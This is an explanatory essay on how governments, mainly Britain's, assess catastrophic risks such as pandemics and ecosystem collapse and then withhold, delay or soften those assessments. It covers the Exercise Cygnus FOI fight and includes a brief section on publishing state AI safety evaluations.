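# When governments withhold catastrophic risk assessments and what that means for AI

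## How governments assess catastrophic risks and decide what to publish

Many governments assess the worst things that could happen to their countries, such as pandemics, floods, war or the loss of the electricity grid. Analysts estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and emergency planners use these risk assessments to decide what to stockpile and rehearse. The analysts work for ministers or presidents, who decide how much to publish. Some assessments are published almost in full, while others are withheld for years or published without their most alarming findings. Since 2023 a few governments have also set up bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, and they have to decide which of those findings to publish too.

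Britain is the best example to study in detail, mostly because the public inquiry into Covid-19 put so many of the documents online. The central document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified survey of the most serious risks to the country. The Cabinet Office compiles it and coordinates the rest of the government. Since 2008 the government has also released a public version, the National Risk Register.

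### From commission to release

In *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, Hargreaves (2023) described the 2016 and 2019 rounds of the risk assessment to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Cabinet Office first asks each department to name the risks in its own area. An internal method paper published by the inquiry (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) gives the conditions for including a risk. In general, there must be evidence that the event has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year (or, for attacks, credible evidence of intent and capability), and the harm must be large enough to strain the national response. A steering group of officials discusses each new proposal. It can set a proposal aside because a more likely risk would have much the same consequences, because the description is too specific, or because there is too little evidence to assess it.

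That last ground is a problem for new dangers, which tend to come with little data. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, transcribed in *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020), Hargreaves said that a large meteor strike was "right at the cusp" but was left out because planners could do so little with it. A risk can therefore be excluded at the earliest stage without a minister's decision. If a department doesn't propose it, or the steering group sets it aside, nobody writes the assessment.

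Each risk included in the assessment is assigned to one department or agency, its owner. The owner drafts the scenario, consults experts, and scores the likelihood and the impact. Impact is scored on seven dimensions, ranging from deaths to damage to foreign relations. Expert panels and Cabinet Office staff challenge the scores, but the owner still writes the assessment, so the department in charge of a policy often grades the danger that the policy is supposed to control.

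The document then needs several approvals, known as clearances. A director general, a very senior official, signs off each risk on behalf of the department's secretary of state. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser clears the whole document from a scientific point of view. But in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023* (2023), Sir Mark Walport, who used to hold the post, explains that the job was to see that science advice was available and carried no overall responsibility for the assessment. Finally, ministers agree the text collectively, which in 2019 they did by "write-round", a letter circulated to the members of a cabinet committee for their approval. Anyone whose approval is needed can delay the document by asking for changes.

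This process produces only the classified version. Publishing the register is a separate ministerial act. In January 2025, a minister told MPs, "Today, I am publishing an updated national risk register," in a statement reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament (2025).

Hargreaves told the peers that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". That may well be true of the scoring, although Hargreaves had run the responsible unit for only six weeks. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require intelligence analysts to resist pressure to shape a judgement and to report honestly even when the result is contentious. American law similarly requires finished intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. But these rules govern how an assessment is written,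 so a government can still withhold one that complies with all of them.

### Worst cases, probabilities and confidence

Each entry in the NSRA describes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill, and the government estimates a 5–25% chance of that scenario over five years. In June 2026, UKHSA, the British health protection agency, gave the usual warning that its own worst cases are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

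A newspaper can misreport these worst-case scenarios as forecasts, and a minister can wrongly dismiss them as "only" worst cases. In 2019, planners worked with a figure of 820,000 excess deaths from an influenza-type pandemic, which was plausible but not expected. Someone also has to decide which extreme scenarios are too implausible to include, and that decision limits how severe the assessment can be before any editing begins.

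Intelligence analysts use a second tool, the probability yardstick, which ties seven phrases to seven ranges. UK government material traces it to Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. These are the current bands:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
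| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says analysts express probability in words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, so a figure like "55%" would look too precise. The gaps between the probability bands are also meant to avoid false precision, but they leave analysts with no phrase for even odds.

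Analysts also rate their confidence in the probability as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on how good the information is, how rigorously they worked, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is, so they can be highly confident that something is unlikely.

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) gives both a likelihood and a confidence rating in its fifth key judgement. It reports "a realistic possibility" that some ecosystems, such as South East Asian coral reefs and boreal forests, "start to collapse from 2030", and that rainforests and mangroves do so from 2050. It rates confidence in this judgement as low.

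"Realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to just under 50%. The analysts therefore thought the event slightly less likely than not, which is a good deal more alarming than the phrase sounds to anyone without the table. "Start to collapse" refers to the onset. The assessment allows about 10 years for the reefs to complete the change and 40 to 100 for the boreal forests. "Low confidence" does not lower the probability. It warns that the estimate could move in either direction, because feedback loops and missing data make the timing hard to pin down. (Further down, the reefs on their own get "medium" confidence, so the headline rating seems to reflect the weakest part of the sentence.)

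It is not obvious whether the 40–50% chance applies to the future the analysts expected or to one in which things have already gone badly. The document is presented as an assessment of a reasonable worst case, but a near-even chance is oddly high for a worst case. The Cabinet Office gives its top likelihood score to anything above 25%.

### The classified assessment and the public register

The 2019 NSRA covered about 130 risks at two levels of classification, Official-Sensitive and Secret. Hargreaves said that the overwhelming majority also appeared in the public register. By that measure Britain is fairly open, and it has become more so. The register's 2023 edition disclosed previously classified subjects, including malicious drones and threats to undersea cables, according to Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new National Risk Register*. The UK government's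 *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, contains 95 risks and follows a policy of being "transparent by default", though some highly sensitive areas remain unpublished, according to the guide.

The two lists can give different information about the same risk. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explains that officials put the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. Because the scales are logarithmic, averaging different impact scores understates the average harm. Suppose one risk in a group scores 3 for impact and another scores 5, and each point means ten times the harm, as it did in 2019. If the milder risk does 1 unit of harm, the severe one does 100, and their average is about 50. The published average score of 4 corresponds to 10 units, which is a fifth of the average harm and a tenth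 of the harm from the severe risk.

The public register can also appear long after the assessment it is based on. Officials finished one NSRA at the end of 2019 and expected to publish the matching register about a year later, when the country was already deep in a pandemic. The 2022 assessment also did not reach the public until 2023. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials now reassess risks on a rolling basis. This should keep the register more current, but it also removes the fixed rounds that let outsiders tell when an edition was late.

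The government defends secrecy on security grounds. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Harris of Haringey* (2020) reproduces an exchange in which the peer asked what ministers had to hide, and whether they could at least show their plans to parliamentary committees in confidence. The minister replied that transparency was important but that the NSRA "has security implications". A year later, a Lords committee read the Official-Sensitive version. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee accepted that some secrecy is justified but called the level of it "unacceptable and unnecessary", and named fear of criticism as one cause. According to a notice on WiredGov, it wanted the government to publish the Official-Sensitive text except where that would directly endanger national security. The committee's view carries some weight because its members had seen the document,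 but the terms of access barred them from discussing its contents, so nobody outside can check their assessment.

### Ways of withholding

Withholding means keeping all or part of an assessment from the public, whatever the motive. It takes several forms, which leave very different traces.

- Never commissioning: nobody asks the question, so there is nothing to request or leak.
- Suppressing: officials or ministers hold back a finished assessment because they dislike its conclusions. The motive is part of the definition and usually the hardest part to prove.
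- Delaying: the assessment comes out, but after the decision or disaster that it could have informed.
- Softening: someone cuts or rewrites the text until it is less alarming than the analysts' own version. Only a comparison of drafts will show this.
- Releasing without announcement: the document goes online with no statement and no minister to answer questions.
- Briefing a few people in confidence: selected readers see the assessment and may not talk about it, as with the Lords committee.
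- Ending a series: the government stops producing a regular report, or abolishes the unit that wrote it.

In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, announced that it was abolishing the group behind *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. ODNI's fact sheet shows that the director's team objected to a draft of the 2025 edition. The government's stated reason is that the draft broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Former officials instead told The New York Times that the passages on climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels, an explanation repeated in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the draft.

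An unfinished draft does not by itself count as a withheld assessment. Analysts need to be able to make mistakes in private, and a half-checked number can do real harm once it is released. But a "draft" label proves little, and a better test is whether anyone is acting on the document. FEMA, the American emergency agency, produced a national risk assessment in 2015. *Attachment list March 2023* (2023), a whistleblower's account, dates FEMA's use of it as authority for requirements on state and local partners to October 2015, when the files were still labeled drafts. PEER's *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, a campaign group's notice from January 2018, described the assessment as still secret.

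It also doesn't count as withholding when officials remove operational detail that would help an attacker, such as which substation to hit. Such detail is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Officials usually put it in a restricted annex that only cleared readers see, and publish the conclusions. It is suspicious when they withhold the conclusions too.

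### What freedom of information laws can reach

Freedom of information (FOI) laws let anyone ask for government records. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a public body 20 working days to answer, though this can be extended. A dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, and ministers can veto disclosure but rarely do.

Some exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act are absolute, including the one for material from the intelligence agencies. Most of those relevant to risk assessments are qualified, meaning the public body must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for refusal. Section 24 covers national security, section 35 the making of government policy, and section 36 the "free and frank" giving of advice. Section 36 rests on the fear of a chilling effect, in which analysts write less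 candidly if they expect outsiders to read their work. Section 22 covers material that the government already intends to publish, so a refusal under it may only delay release. Environmental information falls under separate regulations with a presumption in favour of disclosure.

The American Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified material. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, and agencies can use it even for documents that contain no secrets. In 2018 FEMA withheld parts of four records of its risk assessment under Exemption 5, without citing any security ground. Since 2016 an agency must also foresee actual harm from disclosure in order to withhold a document, and the protection for deliberation lapses after 25 years. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that draft opinions on endangered species could stay private because the agency had not treated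 them as its final view. Under that reasoning, an official who never finalises a document has a decent chance of keeping it private. Freedom of information laws also apply only to documents that exist, so they cannot help if no assessment was written.

### State evaluations of AI

A state AI evaluation is a set of tests that a government body runs on an AI model to see whether it can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards can be bypassed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs them in the United States. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. The developer gives the testers access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The testers ask it expert-level questions about biology or chemistry, have it try to break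 into simulated computer networks, and try to get it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

This measures what a model can do, which is only one part of a risk assessment. Assessors must also judge how likely anyone is to use that ability and how much damage would result. British risk planners have so far made that judgement about AI outside the register's main matrix. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that all risks stay under review and that AI was already listed as a "chronic" risk. The July guide still lists AI as a chronic risk, a category for slow-building problems that the government assesses by a separate method.

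Evaluations are easier to separate into conclusions and test details than most security documents are. A conclusion might be that a model gives a novice useful help with one stage of making a pathogen, or that experts got past its safeguards in an afternoon. The details are the prompts, the model's answers and the exact method that got past the safeguards. Publishing them would create an information hazard and spoil the test, since later models could be trained on the questions. Commercial confidentiality also applies because the models belong to companies, and both countries' FOI laws protect it.

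Announcing that a model already on sale has weak safeguards directs attackers to it, so there is a fair case for waiting while the developer fixes the safeguards, but only for weeks. The British public risk register has typically appeared about a year after the classified assessment it is based on. That delay is tolerable for floods, but a year after an AI evaluation, the developer may well have replaced the model.

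## Pandemic exercises in Britain and the United States

Governments also assess catastrophic risks through exercises, in which officials respond to an invented emergency much as they would to a real one. The organisers then report on what went wrong. These reports tend to embarrass ministers more than ordinary risk assessments do, because they describe the government's own performance. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the British and American governments both had unpublished reports on recent exercises that had exposed serious weaknesses.

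### What Exercise Cygnus found

The largest of the British exercises, Cygnus, ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. It involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, the health service, six prisons and eight Local Resilience Forums (partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies that plan for disasters in each area). Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, ran the exercise and wrote the report, which the government later published as *Annex B* (2020).

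The invented disease was an H2N2 influenza nicknamed "swan flu". The exercise began in the seventh week of the British response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and 1.5% of those people would die. They had lowered the death rate from the official worst case of 2.5% to allow for antiviral drugs. The report gives excess deaths as 200,000–400,000 in one passage and about 450,000 in another. Participants worked from their normal offices and reported to four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee through which ministers manage crises.

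Public Health England finished the report in July 2017. The report described the command structures as sound, but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 lessons. Some organisations came to the exercise without plans, or with plans written so recently that nobody had trained on them, and the national strategy referred to bodies that no longer existed.

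The lessons on hospitals were the most sensitive. When hospitals in the scenario were days from being full, participants considered "population-based triage", in which doctors ration treatment by how likely each patient is to benefit. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had only draft proposals for this. Public Health England wanted officials to work out what would trigger triage, who would order it and whether doctors would comply. It also wanted modelling of how many lives would be saved or lost by closing each service.

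Hospitals also planned to free beds by discharging patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care homes could take them. Nobody could count the available places, because private companies provided much of the capacity. Public Health England suggested contracting with hotel chains, reopening closed care homes and bringing back retired nurses and care workers.

During the exercise, health officials said in a statement that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". The evaluators criticised such reassurances for ignoring the coming peak. A small focus group read some of the exercise's news stories, in which one health body advised carrying on as normal while another cancelled operations. The group thought some people would suspect that "the truth is being covered up".

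### How the Cygnus papers came out

The report stayed inside government for three years. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) acknowledges that the report "was not originally intended for publication". On 20 April 2020, during the first lockdown, Moosa Qureshi, an NHS hospital doctor, requested it under freedom of information law.

*A Timeline of Political Evasion*, published by Qureshi's campaign, Cygnus Reports, is partisan in tone but gives dates and quotes the replies. On 19 May the health department rejected his request as too broad under section 12, which covers requests that would cost too much to answer. Qureshi narrowed it two days later. In June the department replied that it was considering section 35, the exemption for policy-making, and needed more time to weigh the public interest. It extended its deadline again in July, August and September.

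The Guardian had meanwhile obtained a leaked version in May, according to *Report of UK's pandemic preparedness leaves questions unanswered, says doctor* (Dyer, 2020). Qureshi also asked the High Court to order publication. A judge refused permission in August, partly because the department should have decided the FOI request first, so the department's delay also helped to block the court case.

Another person's complaint revealed the cause of the delay. The department told the Information Commissioner that it could not reply until the Health Secretary was "satisfied", and could not predict when that would be. In its *Decision notice* (2020), dated 21 September, the Information Commissioner's Office answered that the law does not require a minister's personal approval. It wrote that accepting such waits as reasonable would give ministers a "pocket veto" over inconvenient requests. It accepted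 that the department was extremely busy with the pandemic, but saw no reason to expect that to change within a month or two. It ordered a reply within 35 days, and a week later made a similar order in Qureshi's case.

Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, published the report on 20 October 2020, four years to the day after the exercise ended. An accessible version followed on 5 November. After Qureshi narrowed the request, the department had repeatedly postponed its decision without ever refusing, so Qureshi could appeal only against the delay.

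The department took longer to acknowledge two further papers. On 3 November government lawyers stated that it held no other relevant documents, and Qureshi dropped the court case. In December the Telegraph published evidence that NHS England had sent the department a paper on triage in December 2017. Qureshi then requested that paper and a companion paper on social care, and in January 2021 the department admitted to holding both. Either a careless search or concealment could explain the earlier denial, and no published evidence shows which it was.

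The department withheld the two papers under section 36, arguing that release would inhibit frank advice. NHS England, which had also received the request, instead cited section 38, on health and safety, saying that patients who read about triage might stay away from hospital when they needed treatment. This is probably the best argument for secrecy in the affair, because it is based on a specific way publication could hurt people.

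On 17 June 2021, the Commissioner ordered the department to release both papers. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021), a notice from Qureshi's solicitors, quotes the reasoning. The Commissioner accepted that section 36 applied but found that the public interest favoured release, because clinicians facing "literally life and death decisions" need a clear framework that the public has had a chance to debate.

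In July 2021, however, the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2021) let the Cabinet Office withhold the minutes of the simulated COBR meetings and the local forums' reports to them. The Cabinet Office had argued that participants must be able to test extreme options without worrying how they would look in public. Qureshi replied that ministers and senior officials were the least likely to be deterred from speaking frankly. The Commissioner sided with the Cabinet Office because participants had produced this material "in the heat of battle", while officials had written the triage and social care papers later, with time for reflection. In addition, the published report already covered the issues raised in the minutes. This seems a sensible limit on disclosure, because it protects people's freedom to say foolish things in an exercise without hiding the findings.

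| Document | Requested | Exemptions cited | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Cygnus report | 20 April 2020 | Sections 12 and 35 | Published 20 October 2020 | 183 |
| Triage and social care papers | 21 December 2020 | Section 36 (health department); section 38 (NHS England) | Released by 31 July 2021 | up to 222 |
| Simulated COBR minutes and local reports | 22 December 2020 | Sections 35 and 24 | Commissioner upheld refusal | – |
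| Exercise Alice report | 19 May 2021 | Section 36 | Published 7 October 2021 | 141 |

Measured against the usual 20 working days, the main report came out roughly five months late.

### Exercise Alice and Crimson Contagion

Exercise Alice was smaller than Exercise Cygnus and got less attention, but it came closer to what happened in 2020. Held in London in February 2016, it simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes how the scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants identified trained staff, protective equipment and hospital beds as critical in the earliest stages. They also asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travellers for fever.

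Public Health England was even more secretive about Alice and the smaller exercises than the health department had been about Cygnus. When Qureshi asked in February 2021 how many exercises the agency had joined since 2015, it refused to give the number on national security grounds. It disclosed in May that there had been 11, which makes the national security claim look very weak in hindsight. In August it refused to release the Alice report. Its successor, UKHSA, published the report in October, more than five and a half years after the exercise.

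The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place much closer to the pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies, several states and hospitals. In the scenario, travellers spread an influenza from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, with 7.7 million needing hospital care and 586,000 dying. The New York Times revealed the exercise in an investigation that Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The article describes agencies competing over who was in charge, and states and hospitals struggling to find out what equipment was in the stockpile.

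HHS had a draft report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), by October 2019. The copy that later appeared online is marked "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified documents. The Times published the report's findings on 19 March 2020. Someone requested the report under the US Freedom of Information Act on 4 May, and HHS released it 135 days later, on 16 September.

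The press reported both countries' main findings months before the official release. In Britain the release added very little, as Dyer found that the published Cygnus report went no further than the leaked one. The American draft was only about five months old when it leaked, and HHS may well have published a final version eventually, so there is less reason to call this suppression than there is with Cygnus. Even for Cygnus, the documents prove delay and ministerial involvement but don't establish the motive.

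### Did secrecy make the response worse?

Tessa Gregory, one of Qureshi's lawyers, said that the government's secrecy about emergency planning had "already cost lives". That can be true only if someone who could have acted on the findings didn't have them, or if publishing them would have forced people who did have them to act.

Ministers had the findings of Exercise Cygnus. Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, chaired one of the simulated COBR meetings, and the government confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* that health ministers had taken part. According to a legal submission published by Cygnus Reports (2021), the Telegraph reported that Hunt "refused to play" when asked to decide whether to turn off ventilators. Officials also tracked the findings in an internal paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), that matches each of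 the 22 lessons to work departments had under way.

In its defence, the government also says that it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Tommy Greene, a journalist who brought the court case with Qureshi, called this unsubstantiated in Leigh Day's *Campaign to have Cygnus report published is successful* (2020). Hallett, the judge who chairs the Inquiry, had far better access to the evidence and found "a failure to learn sufficiently" from past exercises and outbreaks. She also found that ministers had not challenged their advisers enough, and that groupthink often undermined the advice.

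Acting on the lessons of Cygnus would not have been enough. Hallett's first criticism was that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and Cygnus assumed an influenza that had already spread widely. The health department says the exercise was never designed to identify ways of preventing transmission. A government that had acted on all 22 lessons would have had better plans for triage, care homes and mortuaries, but still no system for mass testing and contact tracing.

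Published warnings did not lead to much better preparation. In 2010, after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the British government published a review by Dame Deirdre Hine, who warned that a more severe disease would probably have overwhelmed public health staff more quickly. Preparations still fell short. The American record is similar. According to the Times text preserved by News Sniffer, the US government had studied a possible pandemic in depth three times in four years, under two presidents. HuffPost, summarising the same investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons from Crimson Contagion. Participants in the exercise also knew those lessons. Connecticut's health department sent dozens of people, and Government Technology reported in 2020 that many of them were leading the state's response to Covid-19.

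The evidence that secrecy did harm is stronger for people outside central government. The Inquiry heard that the Cygnus lessons had been kept secret from local government, as Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported for a local government magazine. Only eight local forums took part in the exercise, yet some of its most serious findings were about social care, which councils organise. A council elsewhere could hardly prepare for a wave of hospital discharges if nobody told it that the national plan depended on them.

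In January 2021, with hospitals full again, Qureshi wrote to NHS England that it was very hard to make ethical decisions about scarce resources without national guidance. NHS England had written a triage plan for influenza three years earlier, and Qureshi argued in Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint* (2021) that most of it would apply to any respiratory virus. No one has shown that the plan would have saved lives, and the government might have decided against using it. But it was finished, and the doctors it was written for were asking for it during the emergency.

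The companion paper recorded about 90,000 vacancies in social care and proposed adding beds to care home rooms. On Qureshi's reading, it omitted the risk that patients discharged from hospital would spread infection there. Hospitals in England discharged untested patients into care homes in spring 2020. An outside infection specialist shown the paper in 2018 would quite likely have raised the problem, though officials could have ignored that advice too.

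The effect of secrecy on political pressure is harder to measure. Hallett notes that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. The government had by then held a report to the contrary for two years. If it had published the report in 2017, MPs could have asked each year what had happened to the 22 lessons, and ministers would have found it harder to leave them unfinished. But Hine's experience suggests that such pressure fades. In the United States, pressure would have come too late, because the draft report on the American exercise was only a few months old when the virus appeared.

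On balance, failure to act explains much more of what went wrong than secrecy does. But secrecy probably did some damage in care homes and hospitals, where the people who needed the plans had no other way to get them.

### The new publication rule and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a rule to stop this happening again. The rule, reprinted in the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, would require each of the UK's four governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months of its end, unless national security prevents it. An action plan naming who will do what would have to follow within six months. She also asked for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

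All four governments responded in January 2025. The UK government's position is clearest in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), a progress update from that July. In it, the government promises to publish findings from all "Tier 1" exercises, the largest national ones, unless there are "justifiable reasons not to, such as national security", and warns that this may take up to 12 months. The promise is weaker than the recommendation because it covers fewer exercises, gives the government four times as long, and, with the words "such as", allows reasons other than security. The Cabinet Office explains that debriefing, evaluation and review take time. That is fair for an exercise with thousands of participants, but Public Health England finished the Cygnus report in nine months, and it took another three years to be published.

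Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of the commitment. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), it simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island, with exercise days on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 covering the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation. Unlike Cygnus, it included the early stages, when a government can still try to stop the spread. Ministers promised to publish the findings and planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

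The UK government's new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report on the exercise. That is at least 13 months after the last exercise day in 2025. Counted from that day, the report would miss both the Inquiry's three-month deadline and the government's own 12-month deadline. The government can reasonably reply that the exercise did not finish until the recovery phase in the summer, but a report in December or later would still miss the Inquiry's deadline.

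Officials could have published some findings sooner. On 15 January 2026, 11 weeks after the October exercise day, a minister told the House of Lords that officials had already put interim findings into the draft strategy (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus*). A short interim report within three months therefore looks feasible.

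## Climate and ecosystem security assessments in Britain, Australia and the United States

Security analysts in Britain, Australia and the United States have assessed what climate change and the loss of nature would mean for food, migration and war, and each government has kept at least one of these assessments from the public. Scientists publish most of the underlying evidence themselves, but governments can keep their own judgements of its implications private. Covid-19 gave doctors and journalists an urgent reason to ask for the pandemic exercise reports, but these threats do their damage over decades, so a minister who withholds an assessment of them will probably have left office before anyone can compare it with events.

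### What the British analysts concluded

The UK government's published assessment of global biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse contains seven key judgements. The analysts had high confidence in three of them: that the decline of ecosystems threatens British security and prosperity, that every critical ecosystem is on a path to irreversible collapse, and that losing the most important ones would be highly likely to cause water shortages, much smaller harvests and the collapse of fisheries.

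They had moderate confidence that conflict, migration and competition between states are likely to follow, and that some countries will suffer before others and act to secure their own food and water. They also had moderate confidence that, if states start competing for food, Britain is unlikely (a 25–35% chance) to maintain its food security unless it first makes its food system and supply chains much more resilient. They had low confidence only in the judgement on timing, which gives dates of 2030 and 2050.

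The analysts were most confident about the biology, less confident about the harm to people, and least confident about the security risks, which are the subject of the assessment. A sceptic could fairly call the security analysis one of its weaker parts.

In an annex, the analysts explain how they chose six critical regions: the Amazon, the Congo Basin, the Himalayas, Russia's boreal forests, Canada's boreal forests, and the reefs and mangroves of South East Asia. They searched the scientific literature for features that would make an ecosystem's loss matter to Britain. Then they held five workshops with 81 biodiversity experts, who voted for the features they thought most important. "Scale of impact" came first with 70 votes, and "intactness" came fifth with 29. The analysts counted a region as critical if it had at least three of the top five features.

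That is a reasonable way to pick regions, but the experts voted on features, not dates, and the analysts do not explain in the annex how they arrived at 2030 or 2050. They do give a threshold for the Amazon, which they think is likely to collapse once 20–25% of the forest has gone, in combination with warming and fires. They put the current loss at 17% and warn that the real thresholds could be higher or lower than those scientists have identified.

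### From the planned launch to the 14-page release

Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026), in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, traced the document's history for the House of Commons Library, which briefs MPs. The government was due to publish the assessment in October 2025 but didn't. The Times reported that Downing Street had vetoed it at the last minute because officials worried it was too negative. Ministers have neither confirmed that account nor offered another explanation in their evidence to Parliament. When MPs asked the nature minister, Mary Creagh, whether there had been resistance to publication, she praised the document and did not answer the question.

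Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, then made an FOI request. On 20 January 2026 the government put a 14-page document online, without the launch planned for October. It said the assessment highlighted "opportunities for innovation, green finance and global partnerships", although the document was about crop failure and war. A senior environment official, Andrea Ledward, later told MPs that the timing of the release was "directly linked" to the timing of the FOI request.

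There are some signs that the public text already existed in October. Ledward said officials had developed it as a public document. The text describes six of nine "planetary boundaries" (what scientists consider safe limits on human pressure) as crossed by 2023, and adds that this research was updated after drafting. That update is probably the one from September 2025, which found that a seventh boundary had been crossed. If so, officials wrote the text before the planned launch and changed little afterwards.

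This would mean that officials shortened the assessment for publication and Downing Street then blocked even the short version, two decisions that press coverage tends to treat as one. National security could explain the shortening but hardly the three-month delay, because the government eventually released the short version, and its pages are marked "UK OFFICIAL", the lowest British classification. Someone may also have made further cuts between October and January, but only the drafts would show whether that happened.

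### The published and unpublished versions

Three days after the release, The Times reported that it had seen a longer internal version. ITV had also seen one. The table compares the two outlets' reports with the published text. The first five rows come from the Library briefing's list of The Times' claims, and the last comes from an MP's description of ITV's coverage.

| Subject | Longer version, according to the press | Published version |
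|---|---|---|
| British politics | More polarised and populist politics in the UK | Polarisation will grow "in food and water insecure areas"; nothing specific to Britain |
| British infrastructure | More pressure on infrastructure already under strain | Stress on farming and food supply only |
| Terrorism | Acts of eco-terrorism in Britain | Terrorist groups gain opportunities from political instability; nothing about attacks in Britain |
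| Russia and Ukraine | NATO drawn into conflicts over food sources there | Conflict more likely within and between states; no mention of NATO |
| Himalayas | Rising tension between China, India and Pakistan, potentially leading to nuclear war | Realistic possibility of collapse starting from 2030; nothing about these rivalries or nuclear weapons |
| Disease | Diseases and mass mortality events | Higher pandemic risk and new diseases from animals; no mention of mass deaths |

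The published version keeps the general argument that failing ecosystems lead to scarcity, and scarcity to conflict. It leaves out which states might fight and most of what would happen inside Britain. Britain has a decent diplomatic reason not to name the states, since it has to deal with all of them. The domestic omissions are harder to justify. Officials might reasonably avoid public comment on populism because it is so close to party politics, but that doesn't apply to strained infrastructure, which councils and utilities would need to know about.

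If the press accounts are accurate, the assessment was softened. But journalists pick the most frightening items, and the list they reported gives no probabilities. "Potentially leading to nuclear war" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. The whole document might alarm readers less than the list does.

### Parliament asks for the full text

Members of both houses repeatedly asked for the rest of the assessment in 2026. In February a peer called for full publication in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Global Biodiversity Loss and National Security*. Baroness Hayman, the minister answering, gave the usual caution about worst-case scenarios, that the assessment was a planning tool and "not a prediction". In March an MP asked for "the entirety" of the report, and in the reply printed in Parallel Parliament's *Environment Protection* (2026), Creagh referred to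 the version already online.

The Environmental Audit Committee, a group of MPs that examines the government's environmental record, asked to read the longer version in confidence. It was still waiting for an answer when it questioned four outside experts on 18 May. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), contains the best public discussion of whether the full text matters.

Lieutenant General Richard Nugee argued against worrying too much that only a summary had been published. He had once written a 120-page report on climate change for the Ministry of Defence, which never published it but issued a short, accurate synopsis and acted on the synopsis. He supposed that the same had happened here, and thought the published version stark enough to act on. His experience supports the use of synopses in general, but he could vouch for the ministry's synopsis because he had written the original,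 and he did not claim to know what was in the full report this time. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London said that nobody can tell whether a summary matches the full report without seeing both.

Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, wanted to see the evidence for the stronger claims about impacts and dates. Publishing the full assessment could therefore weaken its conclusions as easily as strengthen them. Redicker accepted that governments avoid publishing such reports partly because publishing them exposes them to scrutiny.

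Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, warned of a "delayed disclosure trap", in which a government that puts off admitting a threat leaves other people less able to deal with it, so the threat grows. Admitting it later is then more frightening and disruptive, which gives the government more reason to delay again. Laybourn did not claim to have shown that this had happened in Britain.

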